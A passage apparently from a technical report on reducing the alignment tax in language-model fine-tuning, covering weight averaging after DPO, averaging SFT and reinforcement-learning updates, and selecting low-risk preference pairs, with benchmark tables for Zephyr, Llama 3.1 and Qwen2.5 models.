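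They recommend an α of 0.2 and tried it on two larger models that other developers had trained with DPO. Each cell gives the original score, then the score after layer-wise averaging. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4, as judge, preferred to those of a GPT-4 model.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B β | 8.10% → 9.32% | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
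| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

All eight scores rose slightly. The win rates did not fall, which is odd because, by the formula, an α of 0.2 means that four fifths of the mixture comes from the model before preference training. In the OpenLLaMA experiments, however, reducing the alignment tax generally lowered reward somewhat, so a developer would have to check the tradeoff for each model.

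Averaging with the "before" model cannot restore anything that SFT removed, because that model has already had SFT. Of the tests used, DROP is the closest to structured text.

Averaging a tuned model with its base model might help more. Jang and colleagues found that this improved sampling in Qwen2.5. Researchers could try the same with Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, to see whether the mixture avoids the wild epidemic forecasts and still follows instructions.

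### Averaging the updates during training

Bansal and colleagues combined SFT and reinforcement learning by averaging their updates to the model's weights at every step. They computed the reinforcement learning update from a batch of problems and the SFT update from a batch of worked solutions, both starting from the same weights. They kept a separate record of past gradients for each method and used it to set that method's step size, so that neither method would distort the other's step size.

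This method had the highest pass@32 on GSM8K at every checkpoint among methods that used one solution per problem. It also kept general scores at the base model's level, while every method with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either direct reinforcement learning or SFT alone, which matters to a user who wants one good answer.

The idea resembles PPO-ptx's mixture of two gradients, but the added text is worked mathematics rather than web pages. It suggests that SFT does less harm alongside reinforcement learning than in a separate stage. The researchers tested the idea only with checked answers and a small model, and reported no results on continuing series, tables or game records.

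### Choosing which preferences to train on

Some preference data lowers performance more than the rest, so a developer can reduce the alignment tax by leaving it out. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) score each pair of answers for three kinds of risk before training with DPO.

One risk comes from pairs on which the model already has a strong opinion:

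> margin = log π_ref(preferred answer) / its length − log π_ref(rejected answer) / its length

A large positive margin means that the model already favours the preferred answer, so training on the pair changes the weights but teaches it little. When the margin is large and negative, training has to make big changes to overturn a strong existing preference. A large difference in length between the two answers is also a risk, because the model may then learn mostly about length. Preference training also tends to be less effective when the pair's vocabulary is close to that of the general tasks the developer wants to protect.

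Kim and colleagues checked each risk by splitting the data into five groups and training Llama 3.1 8B on each group. The average score on five general tests fell by 0.08 points after training on the group with the safest margins and by 3.48 points after training on the group with the riskiest. The groups were the same size, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference.

The full method adds the three risks together and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with harmlessness pairs. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

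| Training data | General tests | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.42 | +8.67 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 |
| Safest 5% | −0.93 | +10.82 |

Most of the protection came from using less data, since a random 5% of the pairs avoided four fifths of the loss. Careful selection mainly made the preference training more effective, but it protected Qwen2.5 7B more clearly. That model's scores on the general tests fell by 1.49 points with all the pairs, 0.70 with a random 5% and 0.13 with the selected pairs.

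The selection requires only one pass of the model over the data at most. However, the developer has to decide in advance which abilities to protect, and the researchers tuned the method's settings on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks. One of those benchmarks is HumanEval, so the results for this remedy do cover code. A developer who wanted to protect a model's ability to continue number series would first have to add a test of it.
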